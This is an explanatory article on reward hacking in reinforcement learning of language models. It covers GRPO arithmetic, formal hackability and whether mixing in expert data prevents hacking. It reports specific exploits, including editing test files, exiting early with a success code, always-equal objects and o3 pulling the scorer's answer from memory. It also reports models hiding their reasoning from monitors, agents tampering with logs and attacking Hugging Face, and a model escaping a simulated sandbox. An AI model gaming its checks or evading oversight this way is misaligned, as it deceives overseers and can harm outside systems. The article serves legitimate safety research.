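# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning of language models, and whether mixing in expert data prevents it

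## How language models are trained with rewards, and what reward hacking is

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning that scores a system's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is a failure in which the score rises without the system doing what its designers wanted. For example, a language model being trained to write software may learn to edit the tests that grade its programs, because an edited test can pass a program that does not work.

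One proposed protection against reward hacking is to mix in supervised training on expert data, meaning responses by people or stronger models that show the task done properly. This might prevent reward hacking, or only delay it or make it rarer. Evidence of a delay or a reduction does not establish prevention.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are responses. We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ are the network's adjustable parameters.

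Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's parameters until it predicts a very large body of text, mostly from the web, well. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it begins with the right name but then continues with executive orders, a deadline in gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began.

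Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts together with good responses and raise the probability of those responses, token by token. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is the example response, $|y^*|$ is its length in tokens, $y^*_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the tokens before that position. The formula contains no reward, so training moves the model towards the example whether it is good or bad. The quality of the trained model therefore depends on how well the examples were written.

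In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model generates its own responses, and a score determines which of them become more likely. The score has two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Its rating serves as the reward. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newer method, a program scores the responses. It runs unit tests on the model's code or compares a final answer with a known one, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Standard recipes combine the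 later stages differently, but all of them put SFT before those stages, so most models caught hacking a reward had already trained on expert examples.

A reward model only approximates human preferences, and Lambert mentions a length-related bias among the difficulties of RLHF. A test suite covers only some inputs. The score that training maximises is therefore a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the designers wanted, such as working code or a correct proof, and they usually cannot compute it during training. A *loophole* is a flaw in the reward or the test environment that lets a response gain proxy reward without true reward.

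### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains, GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick. Each response receives an *advantage*:

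$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $r_i$ is the proxy reward of response $i$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread. Training should make a response more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it scored above the group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative.

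The advantages enter an objective that training pushes up:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $w_i$ divides the response's probability under the current parameters by its probability when the group was sampled, so it starts at 1. The clip function limits $w_i$ to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a well-scoring response has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, making it still more likely doesn't increase the objective on that batch. Most implementations compute the ratio separately for each token. The last term is the KL penalty.

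### One exploit among eight responses

Suppose a prompt asks for a program and the model generates eight responses. Seven are genuine attempts that fail the tests. The eighth overwrites the test file so that every test passes. The rewards are seven zeros and a one, so the mean is 0.125. With the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.33$. The tampering response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.33 \approx +2.65$ and each failed attempt gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.33 \approx -0.38$. Some software divides by seven instead of eight, which gives about +2.47 and −0.35, too small a difference to matter here.

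The push behind the single exploit is as large as the pushes against the seven failures put together. It is also larger than what a success earns when successes are common, as the same calculation for other groups of eight makes plain:

| Responses that pass | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
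| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

The exploit is the only response in the group with a positive advantage, so it is the only one that the reward part of the update reinforces. If all eight responses had failed, every advantage would have been zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the prompt would have contributed nothing to that part of the update.

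This is not a defect in GRPO as such, because a real solution in the eighth place would have received the same +2.65. That is how the algorithm makes progress on hard problems, where only one of many sampled responses may be right. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses fail or nearly all pass. Under Dr. GRPO, the exploit gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, so the signs and the seven-to-one ratio stay the same. Both formulas depend only on the rewards, and tampering earns the same reward of 1 as a real solution.

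The step size and clipping keep each update small, but the effect builds over repeated updates because more groups contain tampering as it becomes more likely. When all eight responses pass by tampering, as in the bottom row of the table, the advantages are all zero again, so the reward creates no pressure to change back.

This can happen even when an honest solution also passes. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analysed a small mathematical model with three possible actions: one that always fails, one that always earns an easy reward, and one that sometimes earns a harder reward. They proved that the average GRPO update eventually moves all the probability to the easy action, whatever the starting probabilities. In one of their calculations, the harder action began nine times as likely as the easy one and earned its reward about 91 percent of the time. Its probability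 rose at first, but the easy action eventually took over. They studied the sum of two legitimate rewards, such as correctness and brevity, but when no response can earn both, the same mathematics describes a single faulty test suite that an exploit always passes and an honest attempt sometimes passes. The proof leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and the three-action model is far simpler than a language model, so the result shows a tendency but cannot predict the outcome of a particular training run.

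Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it, and large training runs generate enough responses for rare behaviour to appear. If a model tampers in one response out of 10,000, a group of eight responses has about a 0.08 percent chance of containing an instance. A run of 100,000 groups would include about 80 such groups, even if the rate of tampering never rose.

### What the KL penalty charges for

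The KL penalty holds the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

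The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over responses from the current policy. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves it less room to increase the reward.

The reference model in the example tampers one time in eight and otherwise fails. Moving to a policy that always tampers, with the relative probabilities of the tampering responses unchanged, raises the average proxy reward by 0.875 and produces a divergence of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02. The penalty would outweigh the gain from the full switch only if $\beta$ exceeded roughly 0.42, and a penalty that strong would equally discourage switching to honest solutions that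 were initially as rare. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, regardless of whether the new behaviour is good. Many implementations set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Reward hacking, then, is gaining proxy reward in a way that does not achieve the true reward, or works against it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this gap into a formal property of two reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward function $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average under $R_2$. The pair is *hackable* relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

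$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $R_1$ is the proxy and $R_2$ is the true reward, this means that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement in training but lowers the true reward. If no such two policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because switching to a choice of rooms with a higher proxy reward never leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

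Language model policies can mix behaviours at random, which can make an otherwise unhackable pair of rewards hackable. For example, a model graded by a test suite might respond in three ways: with a working solution (proxy 1, true 1), by tampering (proxy 1, true 0) or with a failed attempt (proxy 0, true 0). If every policy always responds in one of these ways, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. But a policy that finds a working solution half the time and fails otherwise earns 0.5 on both rewards, while one that always tampers earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so including the mixed policy makes the pair hackable.

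Skalse and colleagues proved that this is generally the case. Suppose $\Pi$ contains an open set, meaning roughly that some policy in it can shift its probabilities a little in every direction without leaving it. Then two rewards that both vary across $\Pi$ can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order. This is because average reward is linear in a policy's visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state), and when two linear functions do not rise in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. For finite sets of policies, their paper guarantees that some useful unhackable proxy exists, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also needs the policies' visit counts not to lie on a single line. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so it is nearer to the open-set case. However,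 the theorem assumes a finite environment, and a real network cannot represent every conceivable policy, so the theorem applies to language models as an idealisation.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it the canonical definition but also notes its strictness. A single pair of policies can make two rewards hackable, even if training would never reach those policies. For instance, a dishwashing reward can count as hackable because some policy could neglect the dishes but solve climate change. Meeting the definition of unhackability guarantees that no hacking will occur, but failing to meet it doesn't mean that hacking will. Experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens and after how much training.

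### Mistakes, overfitting and hidden aims

An ordinary mistake usually lowers the proxy reward. The seven failed programs in the example score zero on both the tests and the designers' goal, so the two match. Occasionally a wrong program passes because the tests happen to miss its bug. One such pass is an accident, but if reinforcement learning makes that kind of bug more common because it keeps passing, the model is exploiting a loophole in the tests.

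Overfitting to visible tests is harder to separate from reward hacking. A program that passes the visible tests but fails on new inputs may be a partial solution that fits the visible cases too closely, which is closer to the ordinary weakness of learning from few examples. It may instead contain a list of the expected outputs and compute nothing, which is reward hacking. Many programs fall between the two. A study's reported hacking rate therefore depends on how it detects hacking. Counting every response that passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set includes both kinds of program, while looking for edited test files includes neither.

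Reward hacking does not require a hidden aim. The advantage formula does not refer to intentions, so a policy can learn to tamper through repeated updates without any plan to deceive its developers. Conversely, a model with a concealed goal could do its tasks well throughout training and earn both the proxy and the true reward. Evidence of hacking is therefore not by itself evidence of a secret goal, and the absence of hacking does not rule one out. Tampering with the tests is a form of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

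### Where the idea comes from

Reward hacking is older than language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described it as a research problem and cited an earlier case in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The paper's own example was a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its eyes. The paper traced such failures to several causes, including goals that a system can only partly observe, rewards computed by another neural network, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also warned that a system that has found an easy way to get high reward is unlikely to stop using it, and the bottom row of the table above shows a modern example.

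The best-known early case is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress round it. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed this to faulty reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal. The rewards for hitting targets had changed the optimal behaviour from racing to circling.

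### Why expert data might help, and why they might not

Clark and Amodei listed learning from demonstrations first among the possible remedies. Most people who play the game try to finish the race, so an agent that imitates them would try to finish it too. Skalse and colleagues concluded that anyone who optimises a reward must restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation, and they named imitation learning as one of the alternatives to optimising a reward. Expert data contain information that a faulty reward lacks. For example, a working program and a doctored test file can both produce a test result of 1, but an expert's solution shows that the designers wanted a working program.

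The 2016 proposal was to imitate people and so avoid specifying a reward directly. Language model developers seldom want to give up the reward, because reinforcement learning can make a model better than the people or models that wrote its examples. They may combine imitation with reinforcement learning, for instance by adding a supervised loss on expert data to the reinforcement learning loss, but this leaves the faulty reward in place. If the model edits the tests in one of eight responses and the other seven fail, that response still receives +2.65, whatever other examples are in the training data.

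The examples can make proper solutions more likely, so that tampering comes up less often for the reward to reinforce. Suppose they cut the rate of tampering from one response in 10,000 to one in a million. A run of 100,000 groups of eight responses would have produced about 80 cases of tampering at the old rate, but at the lower rate it would have about a 45 percent chance of producing none. A run a hundred times as long would produce about 80 cases even at the lower rate.

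## Reward hacking observed in models already trained on expert examples

Developers and outside evaluators regularly see reward hacking in finished models, so the supervised fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning is not enough to prevent it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning to teach models complex tasks such as software development.

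Companies rarely publish the full training recipe of their best models, so whether a particular model was trained on expert examples before reinforcement learning usually has to be inferred from standard practice. That inference is fairly safe for chat assistants and coding agents, but it doesn't establish how many examples there were or what they covered. Experiments with open models, whose developers publish each stage of training, provide some of those details.

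### Cheating on METR's tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published one of the first counts of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In its tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR suspected the difference arose because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

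In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer that the scorer had already computed. o3 wrote code that searched the running process for the scorer's answer and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the program seemed to produce perfect results almost instantly.

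METR's scores play no part in a model's training, so METR took the cheating as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat earlier, in training environments that resembled the tests. METR also warned that its counts were probably too low. When it applied its two detection methods to the same runs of an older model, they found five cases of hacking in total, but only two of those were found by both methods.

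o3 often seemed to know already what its designers wanted, which is what expert data are supposed to show a model. After o3 had produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. (On some other tasks it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.) METR then added instructions to the prompt of another task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero (2026) reproduces the rates in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. o3 planned a hack in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when the prompt asked it not to cheat, 70 percent when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer likely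 intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be chance, but hacking remained common under all of the instructions. If expert data help in cases like this, it must be by making honest solutions more probable, because telling the model what people want adds little.

People who attempted METR's tasks had money at stake, so they too could have gained by cheating. METR knew of only one who had hacked a task in the way the models did, although a few had cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late. Expert data made from such people's solutions would contain almost no cheating.

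Earlier training in good behaviour may not have carried over to METR's tests because, as METR pointed out, the tests are probably closer to the environments where reinforcement learning rewards high scores than to the settings where developers use RLHF and similar methods to teach models to follow instructions. METR thought that more of this instruction-following training, in more varied environments, might be enough to stop models exploiting automatically scored tasks. Both points concern *coverage*, meaning how far the examples of good behaviour include the situations in which a model can use a loophole.

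By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

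| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software, but it gave no percentage and noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

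Rogero describes one comparison in which more capable models generally hacked more and another in which they hacked less. Rogero also summarises a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which reinforcement learning after pretraining was linked to higher rates of hacking. Models that did not hack on the benchmark's ordinary tasks could start again on harder versions, so a rate of zero on one set of tasks is weak evidence that training has removed the behaviour.

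The most serious case arose during an evaluation rather than in training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, sometimes by tampering with logs. The incident is evidence of what these agents were disposed to do, but it doesn't show which part of their training was responsible.

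### Hacking during training

Developers can watch hacking develop because they have access to the training runs. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, March 2025) describes models that hacked coding tasks during reinforcement learning. A reasoning model writes out a *chain of thought* before it answers, and the researchers could read it. In one passage that Rogero reproduces, the model writes that the tests only call the main function and check its return value, so the program can report success at once when the input is empty. In another, it writes that it could make a verification function always return true.

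Developers can use a second model to monitor the chain of thought for signs of hacking, and lower the reward when it finds some. Baker and colleagues also found, as Rogero recounts, that this can teach the trained model to hide its reasoning while it continues to hack. METR concluded that if blatant hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to look harder before deciding that developers had solved the problem. Similarly, a drop in detected hacking after training on expert data could mean that the model hacks less, or that its hacks have become harder to recognise.

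Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again.

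In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10 percent for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share with an exploitable reward was smaller. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments escaped detection. Developers cannot deliberately write expert examples for a loophole that nobody has noticed. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic said that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

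### From cheating to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether a model that learns to hack coding tasks also begins to misbehave in areas that the training did not touch. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two ways in which the Anthropic team introduced the hacks instead of waiting for the model to discover them. In one, the prompt described the hacks. In the other, the team trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents about the hacks, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary pretraining text. The team then prepared this second model for reinforcement learning with a small amount of supervised training on coding transcripts from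 an earlier production run. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the reinforcement learning took place in real programming environments.

The three hacks were exiting the program with a success code before the tests checked its output, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that changed the test report to "passed".

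As the model learned to hack, other misconduct also increased sharply. Rogero lists deception, disruption of monitoring systems and sabotage of AI safety research. Golechha and colleagues note that training on the documents alone had not raised Anthropic's overall measure of misconduct. The increase in this model therefore came during reinforcement learning, not when the model learned about the hacks. Because the team supplied that knowledge, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find such hacks on its own.

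Anthropic then tried to correct the model's behaviour with RLHF. According to Rogero, this removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Testing only the chats would therefore have missed the remaining misconduct. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, worked better. The RLHF result fits METR's suspicion about o3 that good behaviour trained in one setting may not carry over to another. It is only indirect evidence about expert data, because RLHF trains on people's preferences and was applied here after the model had learned to hack.

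### A reproduction with open models

Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters or the details of its training, so outsiders could not tell how much the result depended on them. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download: Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion and 120 billion). They trained the models on competitive programming problems using DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

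In the first version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. The Olmo models had already completed supervised instruction tuning, and OpenAI had fully trained the GPT-OSS models before release. All four models learned to hack under most of the KL penalty strengths the researchers tried, although the largest GPT-OSS model did so less consistently.

The second version is closer to the usual order of training. The researchers began with Olmo models that had finished pretraining and trained them on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks. They then did supervised training on 100,000 examples from a general instruction dataset, followed by reinforcement learning with prompts that did not mention hacking. They ran each model twice. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, while the GPT-OSS models, which had been trained on the same documents, did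 not learn to hack in either run.

Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on the documents hacked at a very low rate when the prompt gave no hint, and the corresponding original models never hacked. The Olmo runs therefore went from rare hacking to frequent hacking, as expected from the arithmetic of GRPO. To encourage this, the researchers had to raise the upper clipping limit, which lets a rare response gain more probability from each batch, and sample larger groups. If a model hacks once in 1,000 responses, the chance that a group contains a hack is about 0.8 percent for a group of eight and about 6 percent for a group of 64.

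The researchers also chose harder problems, of which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent. This made hacking more consistent, especially in the more capable models, probably because honest attempts seldom earned the reward. Because the researchers chose these conditions to produce hacking, the rates in these experiments do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary training.

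The Olmo models, at least, clearly had supervised training on a large set of ordinary examples before they learned to hack, so that training was not enough to prevent it. But the examples taught conversation format, tool use and basic instruction following, and were not expert solutions to the problems on which the models later cheated. The supervised training also stopped when reinforcement learning began, and the runs with synthetic documents had a KL penalty of zero, so nothing in their objective pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Mixing expert data into the reinforcement learning would have maintained such a pull. Golechha and colleagues did not try this, and none of the findings from METR, OpenAI or Anthropic described here comes from comparing the same training with and without expert data mixed in.

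Thorough earlier training did not reliably prevent the GPT-OSS models from hacking. They did not learn to hack from the documents alone, but a configuration mistake led the researchers to run a third version, in which models trained on the documents also received the prompt describing the hacks. Both GPT-OSS models then learned to hack, even though the prompt told them not to. Their earlier resistance depended on their seldom trying a hack, and it failed once the prompt mentioned the hacks. Hacking can also return after it has disappeared. In one long run, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack, then lost almost all its reward, and later learned to hack again more robustly. The researchers could not explain why.

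Golechha and colleagues' results on the KL penalty are relevant because the penalty, like expert data, holds a model near its earlier behaviour. Models learned to hack faster under a weaker penalty, but most still learned to hack at a coefficient of 0.02. In two comparisons, the runs with that penalty also produced more misleading chains of thought, in which the model reasoned about solving the problem properly and then submitted a hack. The researchers were cautious about the cause because they had not repeated the comparisons with more random seeds. If the effect is real, a model kept close to honest text may still produce honest-looking reasoning while submitting hacks. Expert data could have the same effect, so tests of either method would need to check the submitted programs as well as the reasoning.

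Other misconduct emerged much less consistently than the hacking did. The researchers scored each model by its average rate of misconduct across six tests. Among the runs with synthetic documents in which a model learned to hack, scores ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. The highest-scoring model misbehaved 65 percent of the time on one test, Frame Colleague, which accounted for nearly 11 of its 12.8 points. The increase was statistically clear for the larger Olmo model but less clear for the smaller one, because a comparison model trained with the hacks disabled had also become slightly more prone to misconduct.

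Two other differences complicate the comparison with Anthropic's result. In the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models, the documents alone raised the misconduct score before any reinforcement learning, so some of the later misconduct may not have come from hacking. The British team also used a stricter judge, which could have lowered its scores because it counted only clearly malicious behaviour and ignored gibberish or confusion. The team reproduced the hacking in most settings, but not a consistently high rate of wider misconduct, and suggested that larger models might show a stronger effect.

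### Eighty exploitable environments

In August 2026, Anthropic studied the question again, this time using flaws it had not planted. It trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 real reinforcement learning environments that models had hacked in earlier training runs or that its reviewers had found to be hackable. The model developed a strong drive to score well, even through harmful actions. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a related disposition, in which a model infers what its grader rewards and adapts its behaviour accordingly.

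Anthropic tested the model in simulations where another language model supplied the results of its actions. Some of these simulations drew on the Hugging Face incident. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less on the simulated cyberattacks. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the public models differ from the experimental model in many other ways.

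Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long sequences of harmful actions for the sake of a task. It blamed the real incidents it had reported that summer on both reward hacking and the evaluation setup, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did.

The same research found that alignment training environments, which Anthropic uses to teach good behaviour, can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. This somewhat supports the idea of teaching good behaviour alongside tasks that a model might hack. But a substantial reduction still leaves some hacking for the reward to reinforce. The evidence is also indirect, because these environments teach through rewards, whereas expert data give the model responses to imitate.

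## How expert data are mixed into reinforcement learning

Expert examples usually drop out of the training objective once reinforcement learning begins. Since 2025, several research groups have published methods that continue to use expert data during reinforcement learning. They built these methods to help models solve harder problems and paid little attention to reward hacking. But a developer who wanted expert data as a safeguard would probably start from one of them, so each method's effect on the probabilities of expert solutions and exploits matters. All of them leave the reward unchanged, unlike approaches that use demonstrations to calibrate a learned reward or that project updates onto directions supported by clean examples.

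The expert is usually another language model. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled a collection of maths problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong open reasoning model. They dropped solutions that were very long or that an answer checker, Math-Verify, marked wrong, which left about 45,000. The same checker supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, so every expert solution in the collection earns full reward. Several later papers use the same collection.

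### Supervised training first, rewards second

The standard recipe is to minimise the SFT loss on the expert solutions for a few passes through the data, then switch to the GRPO objective. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a schedule for a single weight on the expert data, which is 1 in the first stage and 0 in the second.

After the switch to reinforcement learning, the policy is free to move away from the expert. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained a model on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions and then on rewards. Its responses averaged about 5,000 tokens when reinforcement learning began and gradually shrank to about 3,700. This drift did no harm, since accuracy rose as the responses got shorter, but the objective would equally allow the policy to drift towards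 an exploit.

The supervised stage can also disrupt a model that already has its own way of answering. When Zhang and colleagues trained an instruction-following model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its accuracy on a maths benchmark fell at first, then rose above its starting level, and finally dropped a little as the model overfitted. The best time to switch to reinforcement learning depended on the task. On maths problems, reinforcement learning worked better after thorough supervised training, while on tasks that required calling software tools it worked slightly better after a single pass through the supervised data.

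### A joint loss with a mixing weight

A joint loss keeps both kinds of training going at once:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the GRPO objective with its sign reversed, because training minimizes the loss, and $\mu$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. An earlier, related method is PPO-ptx, the version of InstructGPT's training that mixed in ordinary pretraining text.

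In one problem that Zhang and colleagues use to compare their models, a bus leaves at 7:43 a.m. and arrives at 8:22 a.m., and the model must work out how many minutes the trip takes. The model they started from answered 61. An expert solution might count 17 minutes to eight o'clock and add 22 to get 39. Suppose that a flawed answer checker accepts any response containing the number 39, and that the model writes eight responses. Seven give a wrong answer, and the other lists every whole number from 1 to 60.

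The GRPO part of the loss gives the list an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, as in the earlier example of test tampering, while the SFT part raises the probability of the expert solution. A single update therefore makes both the list and the expert solution more likely, and the wrong answers less likely. The list and the expert solution compete only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If the expert solution's first word gains probability, less remains for the "1" that opens the list, and vice versa.

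Whether the list or the expert solution gains more depends on $\mu$. If all the responses are equally long, the loss gives the list a weight of $(1-\mu) \times 2.65/8$ and the expert solution a weight of $\mu$. At $\mu = 0.1$, the list's weight is 0.30 and the expert solution's is 0.10. The weights are equal when $\mu$ is about 0.25. If all eight responses are lists, every advantage is zero and only the SFT part still acts. A joint loss therefore keeps pulling the model towards the expert solution after an exploit has taken over, which the reward alone never does.

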